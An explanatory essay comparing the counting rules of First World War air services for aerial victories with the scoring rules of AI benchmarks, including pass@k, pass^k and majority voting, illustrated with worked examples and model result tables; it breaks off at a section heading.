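# Counting rules and comparability, from First World War air victories to AI benchmark scores

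## How the air services of 1914–1918 counted victories

An aerial victory is a credit that an air service entered on an airman's record for defeating an enemy aircraft or balloon. The practice dates from the First World War, when each country's air service made its own rules for granting the credit. The rules differed on what counted as defeating an enemy machine, who had to witness it, and how many men could receive credit for it. Writers have ranked the resulting totals against one another ever since, as though they all measured the same thing. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish figures with a similar weakness. They report the share of a set of tasks that their systems solve, and each company's rules are partly its own. The wartime case is simpler, and historians have had a century to find its faults.

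### Claims, victories and aces

An airman who believed that he had defeated an enemy submitted a claim, which became a victory only if his air service accepted it. According to *Between Barons and Wolves* (Shaw, 2012), a thesis on British and German fighter command, recording officers in the British squadrons and adjutants in the German ones compared the pilots' accounts and sent the best supported claims to higher headquarters. These officers had usually seen nothing of the fight. Pilots made many false claims in good faith. A German pilot in difficulty would dive or spin away towards his own lines, and a British pilot who had just fired at him could easily think he had shot him down. Several pilots might also fire at the same machine, see it fall, and each be certain that he had hit it.

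An ace is an airman with at least a set number of victories, now usually five. French newspapers first gave the title to Adolphe Pégoud, who had brought down several German aeroplanes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What does it take to become an “ace”?* The number required in France was five at first and ten from the summer of 1917, according to Accoulon (2022), in *Vies et morts des As*, a study of the lives of 190 French aces. German army bulletins named a pilot at his fourth victory, and he received the Pour le Mérite, the most prestigious Prussian military decoration, at his eighth, according to Accoulon (2021), in *L'As, figure iconique dans la culture de l'entre-deux-guerres*. By the end of the war, according to Shaw, a pilot needed about thirty for the same medal. Smithsonian magazine quotes the historians Raymond Toliver and Trevor Constable, who say that ten was the standard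 in Britain, France and Germany, and that five was an American concession of early 1918, when it seemed unlikely that any American would reach ten before Germany collapsed. Shaw says the British took the figure of five from the French. But Jordan (2018), in *Learning to Fly*, a history of British military flying in the war, says the Royal Flying Corps (RFC), the army's air arm, never really accepted the notion of an ace.

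Today's threshold of five victories was therefore partly standardized later, and some lists of aces include pilots who fell short of it. In 1916, the journalist Jacques Mortane included Roland Garros, who had four confirmed victories, on the first French list. A list for a 2017 commemoration in Paris included Jean Damilleville, who, as Accoulon points out, had none.

Air services still had good reasons to publish totals. Trench warfare produced enormous casualties and few successes for newspapers to report, whereas each air victory gave them a pilot's name, a date and a number. Accoulon compares the French procedure for confirming victories to the rules sporting bodies use to ratify records, and describes journalists ranking pilots as if in an international championship. Young men read the rankings and wanted to fly. Totals also determined rewards. In October 1914 the Michelin brothers, the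 tyre manufacturers, offered 5,000 francs to any airman who shot down an enemy aeroplane and had an attestation signed by the minister of war. The French high command banned cash prizes at the end of 1917, and medals replaced them. Two or three confirmed victories earned a palm on the Croix de guerre.

Accoulon (2020), in *Capitaliser la guerre dans les airs*, calls Britain the notable exception among countries that mostly named their best pilots in official bulletins. When the War Cabinet asked to publish such names in October 1917, the RFC's commander, Hugh Trenchard, refused. He thought it unjust and unwise to treat some squadrons differently from others, or the RFC differently from the rest of the army. The British press had been celebrating individual pilots since 1916, but British totals began largely as internal records that squadrons, wings and brigades each kept for their own purposes.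 This helps explain why the British rules were loose.

### British moral victories and "out of control" credits

A British airman could receive a victory for destroying or capturing an enemy aeroplane, destroying an observation balloon, or driving an enemy aeroplane down "out of control". "Out of control" was a formal category for an aircraft that the pilot saw falling, apparently beyond recovery, but did not see crash. In 1915 and 1916 the British also gave victories for forcing an enemy aircraft to land on either side of the lines.

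This generous list reflected the purpose of fighters, which was to protect the aeroplanes that photographed trenches and directed artillery, and to stop the enemy's aeroplanes from doing the same. A German observer who broke off and went home had failed in his task even if his aeroplane was intact. British commanders counted such results as successes, and historians call the credit for thwarting an enemy without destroying his aircraft a moral victory. Shaw defends the out-of-control category on much the same ground, arguing that driving an enemy from the sky was a temporary tactical success even if he survived. The credit is a defensible measure of that success, but it misleads when added to a count of destroyed aircraft. In 1916, a pilot who forced the same German to land on three mornings could in principle receive three victories without destroying his aircraft.

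Geography had the same effect on the British. They fought mostly over German-held ground because their commanders insisted on a continuous offensive, and the prevailing west wind carried the fighting further east. Any wreck therefore usually lay where British officers could not inspect it. A pilot who followed his victim down to confirm the crash ended up at low altitude behind the German front, exposed to other German fighters and to machine-gun fire from the ground on the way back. British headquarters therefore did not require an independent witness on the ground, and Shaw notes that it often had only the pilots' accounts, which frequently contradicted one another.

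A squadron sent each claim to its wing, which passed it to the brigade. Either headquarters could accept or refuse the claim, and sometimes one confirmed a victory that the other did not. The RFC's daily communiqué closed at four in the afternoon, so an evening fight might appear under a later date and be mistaken for a separate fight. British totals also included, under the heading "out of control", many claims that another air service would have left unconfirmed.

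By 1917, claims in the looser categories were overwhelming the system. British pilots could submit fifty claims on a busy day. On 21 July 1917, Raymond Collishaw, a Canadian in a British naval squadron, dived with four other Canadians on about twenty German fighters over Passchendaele and claimed three of them as "out of control", according to the Canadian government's official history of Canadian airmen.

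The Royal Air Force (RAF), which the government formed from the RFC and its naval counterpart in April 1918, had tightened the rule by May, though it is hard to establish by how much. According to the usual account, the RAF dropped out-of-control victories from pilots' reported scores but still counted them towards decorations, and pilots kept the credit if the enemy machine seemed too badly damaged to avoid a crash. Shaw reports only that the British began to discourage such claims late in the war. In August 1918, four fighter squadrons of a British brigade were still adding "crashed" and "out of control" victories together. Their total for the twenty-four hours to 4 p.m. on 10 August was 28, against six pilots lost. According to the official history published by the Government of Canada, the brigade's estimate was certainly mistaken. Because the figure is a brigade's total and not a pilot's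 personal score, it does not prove that the reform failed, but it suggests that the category was still in use after May.

### Whether the British divided a victory

Sources disagree on how the British credited a victory shared by several airmen. The U.S. Air Force's *World War I Aerial Victory Credits* states that the RFC divided one credit equally among the men responsible, so that four men would receive a quarter each. *Above the Trenches* (1990), a register of the British Empire's fighter aces by Christopher Shores, Norman Franks and Russell Guest, is the source for a more varied account. The squadron or wing counted one aircraft, but each pilot might receive a full victory. Some squadrons credited only the unit, and others listed shared victories separately from a pilot's solo ones. On this account, nobody divided victories into fractions, a practice that became common only later. Shaw,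 citing the same page of the register, says that two pilots sometimes received half a victory each and sometimes a full victory each.

Some of the conflict disappears when men in the same aircraft are considered separately from men in different aircraft. Shaw reports that the British, like the Germans, credited the pilot and observer of a two-seater with a victory each, which rules out an equal division between them. As a rule of thumb, British squadrons credited the pilot of a two-seat fighter with every victory and the observer with those in which he had fired his gun. According to the Canadian government's official history, the two-seater pilot McKeever and his observers reached their eighth victory eighteen days after McKeever's first claim, in June 1917. If the RFC had split each credit between pilot and observer, McKeever's share would have been four.

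The evidence better supports the view that the British were inconsistent in crediting men in different aircraft. The U.S. Air Force makes its statement only in passing, about a foreign service, in the introduction to a list of American credits. Shores, Franks and Guest compiled their register pilot by pilot, and a uniform rule of division would have left halves and quarters throughout it. The occasional halves that Shaw reports are consistent with a few squadrons keeping records in their own way. A British order requiring division would weaken this conclusion, but neither the U.S. Air Force nor Shaw cites one. Shaw adds that by late 1917 the British were actively discouraging shared victories, in which two or more airmen received credit for one defeated aircraft, though some were still credited well into 1918.

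Shaw concludes that one British pilot's claims are roughly comparable with another's, because both flew under the same rules. The evidence on how squadrons shared credit weakens this conclusion, since two pilots in squadrons with different sharing habits could do identical work and finish the war with different totals.

### French and American rules

France credited an airman with a victory for destroying an enemy aircraft, but not for driving it off. The French air force's commemorative leaflet *2017, l'année des As de la 1re Guerre mondiale* (2017) gives two conditions for a confirmed victory. The enemy machine had to be destroyed over French territory, and either friendly troops on the ground had to observe its destruction or two other pilots had to testify to it. French territory included a wide area under German occupation, so the first condition did not confine French pilots to their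 own side of the lines. Read literally, that condition would have ruled out victories over Belgium, where French squadrons also fought, and the leaflet cites no wartime order. It is therefore safer to treat the leaflet's account as a summary of French practice than as the wording of a rule.

A somewhat different version of the rule, widely repeated, requires one independent witness, who could be an infantryman, an artillery observer or another pilot. It sorts confirmed victories into aircraft that fell in flames, crashed, broke up in the air or were captured. This version usually appears without a supporting document, and the air force's condition of two pilots is stricter. Under both versions, the French service recorded an aircraft that fell out of control and vanished into the haze as a "probable" and left it out of the pilot's total, which is the most important point for comparison with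 Britain.

The French air service was strict about the evidence that an aircraft had gone down, but it then gave a whole victory to everyone who had contributed. The U.S. Air Force describes cases in which as many as sixteen men, eight pilots and their observers, each received one credit for a single German aeroplane. Accoulon also records that the high command sometimes validated a victory collectively. A French airman's total is therefore fairly good evidence that aircraft fell, but much weaker evidence that he brought them down himself.

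American airmen joined the war late, and in the first months many of their units served under British or French tactical control. The controlling service confirmed their victories by its own rules. When the Air Service of the American Expeditionary Forces began to operate independently, it set up its own system. According to the U.S. Air Force, an airman had to destroy an enemy aircraft in flight or force it down in Allied territory. Aeroplanes on the ground did not count, but an inflated balloon on the ground did. Every claim needed a witness, and a confirmed claim became an official credit only when headquarters issued a general order. For shared victories, the Americans chose the French system, which gave each man a whole credit.

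The Air Service also accepted credits that the British and French had awarded to its members, but it ignored those that Americans had earned in foreign service before they joined. An American with three victories in a French squadron and two more after his transfer had the five usually required of an ace, but he has only two on the American list. The 17th and 148th Aero Squadrons, which flew under British control in the summer of 1918, received their credits by British standards. The American list therefore combines victories counted under different rules, and later American historians added to the problem by recalculating the shared credits as fractions.

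### The German rule of one pilot per victory

The German air service counted each aircraft brought down as one victory and credited it to one pilot. Shaw, who relies on the register of German aces by Franks, Bailey and Guest, reports that a pilot could generally claim only an enemy aircraft he had destroyed or forced to land inside German lines, and that pilots could not share victories. If two pilots claimed the same aircraft and their superiors could not decide between them, the credit went to the unit instead. The exception was for two-seater crews, whose pilot and observer each received a victory.

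A German pilot wrote a combat report stating whether the enemy had fallen on the German side of the lines (*diesseits*) or on the far side (*jenseits*), or had only been forced to land. His commanding officer sent the report to the headquarters of the army in whose sector the pilot flew, which forwarded it to the commanding general of the air service, whose staff numbered and published each victory they accepted. Victories on the German side were easy to confirm because the wreckage or the captured crew was usually available. For aircraft that fell beyond the lines, the pilot needed a German witness. By the usual account, Kurt Wintgens brought down two French aeroplanes, on 1 and 4 July 1915, but received credit for neither because both fell on the Allied side. His first confirmed victory came on 15 July.

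Strict rules were easier for the Germans to meet than they would have been for the British, because the Germans fought mostly above their own positions, where their infantry could witness the fighting. Rejected claims did not count towards a pilot's official total, although pilots might keep their own count. Shaw judges German reviewing more thorough than British reviewing on the whole, but has no doubt that the Germans credited their pilots with more aircraft than fell. The German system began to falter in February 1918, and only unit records survive for the fighting after August, so even a total from the most careful of the services may rest on two grades of evidence.

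### Belgium, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Romania

Belgian rules were, on paper, among the hardest to satisfy. An enemy aircraft had to fall within friendly lines, or friendly troops on the ground had to see it fall behind German lines. A fellow pilot's word did not count. Unconfirmed claims came to outnumber official victories. Yet the lists of individual Belgian aces include confirmed victories for aircraft forced to land or out of control, and they count each shared victory in full for every pilot involved. Either the authorities made exceptions or the written rule reflected their intentions more than their practice.

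The Italians accepted a victory if the aircraft fell in Italian-held territory and someone could confirm it there, or if other Allied pilots or ground observers independently confirmed its destruction. Pilots and gunners who shared a victory each received full credit for it. In June 1918 Pier Piccio, an ace who had become inspector of fighter units, drew up instructions calling for at least two confirmations from artillery, balloon or front-line observers. An intelligence office hastily compiled the final Italian list in January 1919, using criteria that are now unknown, so it is unclear how much Piccio's instructions influenced it.

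Austria-Hungary gave a full victory to every crew member who had contributed significantly, whether he flew a fighter or manned a gun in a reconnaissance aircraft. It also counted aircraft that its airmen had forced to land. Early in 1918 the authorities limited credit to one verified victory per combat claim, but they returned to full credit for all after six to eight months. An Austro-Hungarian gunner's total can therefore depend on when his victories occurred.

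Romania chose the opposite principle in 1916. Each downed aircraft counted as one victory, and if several airmen had attacked it, the one who delivered the final blow received the credit. If nobody could tell who that was, the credit went to the squadron or group.

### One aircraft and four airmen

In a hypothetical fight, two aeroplanes, each carrying a pilot and an observer, attack one enemy aeroplane. All four men fire and contribute. In the first version, a soldier on their own side sees the enemy machine hit the ground. In the second, it falls behind enemy lines, apparently beyond recovery, and only the four airmen see it go down. The table lists the credits for both versions under each service's rules.

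| Air service | Ground witness sees the crash | Seen only falling, behind enemy lines |
|---|---|---|
| British, with full credit for each man | 4 | 4, if headquarters accepts "out of control" |
| British, as the U.S. Air Force describes it | 1 (a quarter each) | 1 (a quarter each), on the same condition |
| French | 4 | 0; the service notes a probable |
| American | 4 | 0 |
| German | 2, for the crew of one aircraft; none for individuals if the dispute defeats their superiors | 0 |
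| Belgian | 2 for the pilots; treatment of observers unclear | 0 by the written rule, though aces' lists contain exceptions |
| Italian | 4; from June 1918 a second observer has to confirm | 0 |
| Austro-Hungarian | 4; 1 during the restriction of 1918 | Unclear |
| Romanian | 1, or 0 for individuals if the squadron takes it | Unclear |

One wrecked aircraft can produce between zero and four individual credits. In Britain, a falling aeroplane that may have landed safely can also produce four. The British rows are based on the rules before May 1918, and a squadron that credited shared victories only to the unit would have given these four men no individual credits in either case. In the German row, one aircraft can produce more than one credit even though only one pilot can be credited, because the observer receives his own.

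The rules can change which pilot ranks first. Suppose that one of these pilots has ten such fights, five ending in a crash before a ground witness and five in a fall behind enemy lines. A second pilot, alone in a single-seater, brings down six aircraft in full view of friendly infantry, which gives him six victories under every set of rules in the table. The first pilot leads with ten under the generous British reading but has only five under the French rules. If the British really did divide each victory into quarters, he has two and a half, too few to be an ace. Under the German rules he has at most five, or none if the other crew is given the credit in every dispute.

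### The same questions about an AI score

In AI, a model is a trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to measure models. The model usually works on the tasks through a harness, which some sources call a scaffold. The harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and retries. The score is the total credit earned on the benchmark divided by the number of tasks counted. A model that earns full credit on 120 of 200 tasks, and nothing on the rest, scores 60%.

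The air services counted an airman's victories without dividing them by the number of missions he flew, and this omission can matter a good deal. Smithsonian magazine gives an example from the Second World War. The German pilot Erich Hartmann had 352 victories and the leading American, Richard Bong, had 40, but Hartmann flew 1,425 missions, while even the most active Allied fighter pilots flew only 250 to 400. A benchmark score is already divided by the number of tasks, which seems like an improvement, though someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

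Benchmark designers must define a solved task, as the air services had to define a victory, and decide whether a nearly correct answer earns any credit. The harness complicates the question of who gets credit, because a model with a search engine and a calculator is somewhat like a pilot with a gunner behind him, and the published score usually carries only the model's name. An automatic checker, a human grader or an independent tester may confirm the result, as an infantryman might have confirmed a crash. If only the developer checks it, the score is self-reported. Runs that crashed or ran out of time are roughly comparable to unconfirmed claims, and a tester can count them as failures or leave them out of the total used to calculate the score.

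Readers of a benchmark score also need to know how many attempts the rules allowed, because a model can take the same task a hundred times and its developer can report the first result, the average, or the best. This question hardly arose over the Western Front, where a pilot could not restart a combat with the enemy back in his starting position.

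## What a recount of the air records can and cannot repair

The American records give the best measure of how far a crediting rule inflated the totals. According to Norman Franks and Frank Bailey's 1992 register of American and French aces, the Air Service gave 1,513 whole credits for 756 aeroplanes and 76 balloons. That is about 1.8 credits for each of the 832 targets.

The average combines solo and shared victories. In 491 of these victories, a single airman brought down the target and received one credit. The other 341 were shared and produced 1,022 credits, an average of almost exactly three each. Shared victories therefore accounted for 41% of the targets but 68% of the credits.

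The figures hold up when checked, apart from small discrepancies. When Air Force historians reviewed the records in the 1960s, they also found 491 victories each credited to one man and 1,022 shared credits, but they counted 342 shared targets instead of 341. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Fact Sheet Alphabetical List* gives 781 aircraft and 73 balloons, or 854 targets. Dividing the total credits by 854 still gives nearly 1.8 per target.

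### Historical Study 133

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerial Victory Credits Preface*, Air Service historians in France compiled the first list of American credits just after the armistice. Their successors revised it in 1920 and 1931. In 1965 the Air Force approved a new accounting, and two reserve officers did most of the research, with help from British and French archives. The Air Force published the result in June 1969 as Historical Study 133.

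The study replaced whole credits with fractions. Two men who had shared a victory each got half, and four men each got a quarter. Readers could see which credits were shared and add up the whole list to find the number of aircraft destroyed. But researchers also began adding up each flyer's fractions and treating the sum as his victory total, as the U.S. Air Force explains. Nobody had awarded those totals in 1918. An observer with five victories, each shared only with his pilot, now had a total of 2.5 and was no longer an ace.

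The Air Force has since gone back to whole credits, which show what the Air Service awarded each man, and warns readers not to add them together to count enemy aircraft. Fractions give the right count of aircraft but don't show what was awarded. The two methods are still confused. The Western Front Association's *The Top German Aces Of The Great War* (2008) reports that the French and Americans allowed fractions as small as an eighth. Neither service did so during the war, and the American fractions probably come from the 1969 study.

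| | Whole credits | Divided credits |
|---|---|---|
| All Air Service victories | 1,513 | 832 |
| Air Service aces | 118 | 71 |
| Eddie Rickenbacker | 26 | 24.33 |
| Frank Luke | 18 | 15.83 |

The figure of 118 aces comes from the Air Service's history, compiled after the war under Colonel Edgar Gorrell, and the figure of 71 from Study 133. Some of the difference may reflect corrections to the list, but the change of rule probably explains most of it. *Credit Where It's Due* (2023), by the former Air Force historian Daniel Haulman in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the totals for Rickenbacker and Luke, the two leading Air Service aces, and describes the lower figures as their totals by Second World War standards. This can be only partly true of Luke, because many of his victories were over balloons, which did not count in the later war, and he loses only 2.17 credits, too few to account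 for them. His lower figure must reflect the later rule on sharing but not the one on balloons.

Dividing shared credits cuts the total for the whole service by 45%, but Rickenbacker's by only 6% and Luke's by 12%. Correcting every American total by dividing it by 1.8 would leave Rickenbacker with about 14 victories, ten fewer than his actual share. The average correction is nearly useless for an individual because some men shared most of their victories and others hardly any, so correcting a man's total requires going through his victories one by one.

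### What the historian needs for each victory

A chronology published by the 117th Air Refueling Wing, an Air National Guard unit, records a shared victory from around the start of October 1918. Lieutenants Coolidge and Garnsey joined Lieutenants Jones and Simonds of the 147th Aero Squadron, who were flying with the 94th, to destroy a Halberstadt near Bois-le-Ville at 17:40. It was Coolidge's sixth official victory, Garnsey's first, and the fourth for both Jones and Simonds. Because all four names are available, the recount is easy. Each man gets a quarter credit instead of a full one, so Garnsey drops from 1 to 0.25, and Jones and Simonds each drop from 4 to at most 3.25.

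The current official list makes this harder because it doesn't name the men who shared each victory. Each line gives only the flyer's name, rank, service, squadron and crew position, the number of credits, the type of target and the date. A researcher using the list would find two credits in one squadron and two in another, and might reasonably conclude that each squadron had shot down its own aeroplane. Haulman describes the same omission in the list for the Second World War. The historians had prepared a card for each credit with the names of any pilots who shared it, but they left those names out of the printed list. In such cases the information exists, but a recount depends on obtaining the cards or the original orders.

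The 17th and 148th Aero Squadrons were the American units that received credits by British standards in the summer of 1918. If a pilot in the 148th sent three German aircraft down in flames and saw three more fall out of control behind German lines, he could have six victories. A pilot in the 94th who did the same would have three under the American rule.

Dividing shared credits does not correct for out-of-control victories. The official list distinguishes aeroplanes from balloons, but it has no column for how an aeroplane fell. A researcher can use the squadron numbers to exclude the two units with British-style credits, or go back to the combat reports and remove their out-of-control victories. Removing them would apply the American rule to those units, provided that the reports survive and describe each fall clearly, but it would not show how many of the removed aeroplanes crashed. The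 American list also omits the victories of at least forty American aces who served only in British units, which is a further problem for any national ranking.

### Edward Mannock and the enemy's losses

The most disputed British total belongs to Major Edward Mannock, who died in July 1918. The Western Front Association reports that in 1919, when he received a posthumous Victoria Cross, he was officially credited with 73 victories. It says an unofficial committee of "self-appointed air combat auditors" later reduced the number to 61. A biographical page, *Edward "Mick" Mannock* (2001), attributes the lower figure to the historian Norman Franks. Air & Space Forces Magazine still used the higher one in 2023.

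The figure of 73 may have begun as Mannock's own count. On 24 July 1918 he told his friend Ira Jones by telephone that he had caught up with the Canadian pilot Billy Bishop at 72, a number that apparently included unofficial victories. He shot down one more aircraft two days later, on the flight that killed him.

Mannock's 73 victories place him third among the war's aces, behind Manfred von Richthofen with 80 and the Frenchman René Fonck with 75, and one victory ahead of Bishop. The auditors' reduction to 61 drops him to fifth, below Bishop. But Bishop's 72 includes victories he claimed on solo flights behind enemy lines, where nobody on his own side could have confirmed them. Reducing Mannock's total while keeping Bishop's wartime total ranks the two men by different rules, which is the fault the audit should have removed.

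Both of Mannock's totals are based on British credits, so neither is a count of German losses. To test a credit, a historian looks for a German loss that matches the date, time, place and type of aircraft in the British combat report. If there is a match, the victory is probably genuine, unless several pilots have claims that match the same loss. If a complete German record shows no aircraft missing or damaged, the claim was almost certainly mistaken. If the German record has disappeared, the historian cannot check the claim this way.

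A claim by the German pilot Josef Jacobs shows why the enemy's side of the story matters. On 1 February 1916 Jacobs claimed a French two-seater, but at the supposed crash site its crew were unharmed and the machine was undamaged. The claim stayed unconfirmed, though under the British rule on forced landings the encounter might well have counted as a victory. Jacobs finished the war with 48 confirmed victories and 12 unconfirmed.

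Missing records leave a range of possible totals. If a pilot has twenty out-of-control victories, and German loss records survive for eight of them and confirm two, the true total could be anywhere from two to fourteen, because the other twelve could all be mistaken or all be genuine. Applying the confirmed rate of one in four to the missing cases would give a total of five, but this estimate is unreliable because the records did not disappear at random. Some units and months have much better records than others, and the fighting in those months may have been quite different.

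German totals are easier to test because most of the fighting took place over German-held ground. The Germans usually had the wreck of a British aeroplane, and the British knew that it had failed to return, so a historian can compare a German credit with evidence from both sides.

This advantage was smaller late in the war, once German confirmation and record-keeping had begun to falter. Some leading aces scored all their victories in that period. Gustav Dörr's 35 date from 17 March to 30 October 1918, whereas Karl Allmenröder's 30 date from February to June 1917. Dörr may well have brought down more aircraft than Allmenröder, but the evidence for his total is weaker, even though both flew for the service with the best reputation for checking claims.

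### Recount, rerun and unrecoverable record

A recount applies a different counting rule to existing itemised records to get a new total. Study 133 was a recount, and so is dividing credit for the Halberstadt into quarters. The method works for shared credit wherever the records name every participant.

A recount under a looser rule also needs the claims that the air service rejected, so official lists of victories, which omit them, are a poor source. David Putnam, an American who flew in French and American units, claimed at least 34 victories and received credit for 13. Details survive for 16 of the unconfirmed claims, but nothing more is known about the remaining claims, of which there were at least five. A historian estimating Putnam's total under British rules could start with the 13 and examine the 16 individually, but could only guess at the rest.

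When the records do not allow a recount, the alternative is to rerun the test under the new rule. This is often possible with an AI model, if the model and the tasks are still available, but not with an air combat of 1918. If no German record survives for an out-of-control victory, the historian can state the uncertainty but cannot replace the old credit with a better one.

### The missing denominator

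Even a perfect list of destroyed aircraft would leave out fights that ended without a result, a weakness it would share with the totals of Hartmann and Bong. It also would not show whether a pilot had met inexperienced opponents every morning or patrolled an empty stretch of front.

The Western Front Association gives Allmenröder a rate of one victory every 3.1 days. Its own dates for his first and last victories, 16 February and 26 June 1917, are 130 days apart, or one victory every 4.3 days. Neither figure measures his skill well, because he might fly several times on a busy day and not at all in bad weather or on leave.

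The American service as a whole has a rough denominator. Its squadrons flew more than 35,000 hours over the front lines, or about 42 hours for each of the 832 targets. But these hours include photography and bombing flights, on which a crew could avoid a fight and still do its job well. The 117th Air Refueling Wing's chronology records that on 3 October 1918 fourteen aeroplanes of the 17th Squadron dropped 51 bombs on Caudry and stopped all rail traffic there. The bombing added nothing to any pilot's victories. Where a pilot's logbook survives, a historian can calculate victories per flight or per hour. Combats are harder to count, since an airman had little reason to write a full report of an enemy who got away.

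The missing denominator also makes national comparisons hard to interpret. By the Western Front Association's count, Germans make up about 20% of the airmen with five or more victories but 48% of those with thirty or more. Better pilots, longer service at the front, more frequent targets or different crediting rules could explain this, and the totals alone cannot distinguish between them.

The aviation writer Wayne Ralph, a former editor of the Canadian magazine *Wings*, objected most strongly to such comparisons. He argued in 2008 that overclaiming was inevitable and varied by theatre, nation and individual. He complained that books about aces treat air combat like a sporting event with medals, and wrote that any conclusions from "such simplistic rankings are meaningless". The variation undermines the rankings because uniform overclaiming would have raised every total in proportion and left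 the order unchanged.

Ralph is right about the international table, but not every ranking within it is "meaningless". Rickenbacker has more credits than Luke under either rule on sharing, since even his divided total of 24.33 is well above Luke's undivided 18. That is a real result about the credits the two men earned, but it does not show that Rickenbacker was the better pilot, because neither total is divided by the number of fights. Ralph's word does fit the ranking of Bishop and Mannock, which depends on which of Mannock's totals one accepts and on some of Bishop's victories that had no witness.

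## One attempt or many at each task

A language model, an AI model that writes text, chooses each word partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. A tester who runs every task several times needs a rule for turning the mixed results into one score, and five such rules are in common use.

Suppose that a model attempts one mathematics problem ten times and gets it right three times.

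Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. The tester could stop after one attempt at each task, but with ten available it is better to average the results of all ten, without selecting an answer from among them. A problem solved in three of the ten attempts then adds 0.3 of a solved task to the total.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. It equals the score the model would get if someone who knew the correct answers chose which attempt to submit for each task.

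Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the share of tasks solved on every one of k attempts. It doesn't involve selecting among the attempts either.

Under a majority vote, written cons@k or maj@k, the model makes k attempts and a program submits the most common answer. The program compares the answers only with one another, so it does not need the correct answer. If three of ten attempts give the correct answer, that answer wins when the seven wrong answers are all different but loses when four of them agree.

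Best-of-n also submits one attempt out of many, but chooses it by a selection rule, such as the model's own confidence or a second model's rating of each attempt. The rule can't use the correct answer, because best-of-n would then be the same as pass@n.

A grader needs the answer key under all five rules, but only pass@k uses the key to decide which attempt counts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much this raises the score. They tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems, each with tests that a correct program had to pass. With one attempt per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7%. With a hundred attempts, it solved 44.5% when the submitted attempt was the one with the model's highest average confidence per word or word fragment, and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick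 the attempt. Choosing by average confidence therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that choosing by the tests gave. Choosing by total confidence over the whole program could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

### Calculating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds. Chen and colleagues point out that the result can vary a great deal from one test to the next. They made 200 attempts at each problem instead, and used all of them to estimate pass@k for any k up to 100. For a task with n attempts, of which c succeed, their estimator is

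pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The top of the fraction counts the groups of k that contain only failures, and the bottom counts all the groups of k. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves the share of groups with at least one success. The tester works this out for each task and averages over the benchmark.

For the mathematics problem, n is 10 and c is 3, which leaves seven failures. When k is 1, the fraction is 7/10 and pass@1 is 30%. When k is 5, there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures and 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts. The fraction is 21/252, or 8.3%, so pass@5 is 91.7%. When k is 8 or more, the estimate is 100%, because any eight attempts must include a success.

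One shortcut uses the 30% success rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts as 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives results that are too low on average, because it is equivalent to drawing attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can appear twice in a group of five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that Chen and colleagues' estimator averages over groups of past attempts to estimate the chance of success in k future ones.

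The formula also gives badly wrong results if n counts something other than attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) constructs an example in which a single program passes four of its ten tests. The program has failed by the usual standard, but a script that counts the ten tests as ten attempts reports a pass@5 of 97.6%. For a second program that passes two of five tests, the same proportion, the script reports 100%.

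Pass@k ignores the failed attempts at a task once one succeeds, much as the air services' totals left out fights without a result. But an AI developer can publish k, the number of attempts, while the equivalent count is missing for most pilots.

### Two models and three rankings

Model A solves half of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solves the others. Model B solves every task 40% of the time.

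| | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 98.3% | under 0.1% |

A's score is the same for any number of attempts. B has a 1.7% chance (0.6^8) of failing all eight attempts at a task and a 0.07% chance (0.4^8) of succeeding on all eight. Two attempts are enough to reverse the ranking, since B's pass@2 is 64%.

A majority vote could rank B above or below A, depending on how B's wrong answers are distributed, even though B's pass@1 is 40% either way. If B's wrong answers to each task are spread evenly over six alternatives, the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and each wrong answer gets 10%, so with 64 attempts the right answer wins more than 99% of the time. If B always makes the same mistake on a task, that wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on average, and the right answer wins outright on about 4% of tasks.

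Real models fall between A and B, and some come close to one or the other. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. The 507 tasks were office jobs such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and each model attempted every task 20 times. A program then checked whether the company's database had ended in the correct state. The last two columns below are recounts from the published numbers of tasks that each model solved on all 20 attempts or on none.

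| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20, as published | Solved 20 times out of 20 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 25.2% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 6.1% |

GPT-5.4 scores seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra on single attempts and twenty higher on pass@20, but sixteen lower on pass^20. Like model A, Astra either always or never solves about three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 is that consistent on a fifth of them. It has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models but solves few tasks reliably.

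The published pass^20 figures depend on which of two formulas is used. One, the counterpart of the pass@k estimator, is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. When k equals the number of attempts, a task scores zero unless every attempt succeeds. Li and colleagues instead raised each task's success rate to the power k, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95^20, or 36%. They acknowledge that this is biased, but prefer it because the first formula, which is unbiased, gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes and so barely distinguishes weak models. Their choice raises GPT-5.4's score by more than five points.

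Claude Opus 5's published pass^20 exactly matches the share of tasks it solved all 20 times, 241 out of 507. The biased formula would very likely have given a higher figure, since every task solved 17, 18 or 19 times should have added something. Opus 5's figure therefore probably comes from the unbiased formula, and the others in the table from the biased one. The models rank in the same order if only perfect records count, but Opus 5 then leads Astra by about two points, compared with 0.6 in the published figures.

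### The origin of pass^k

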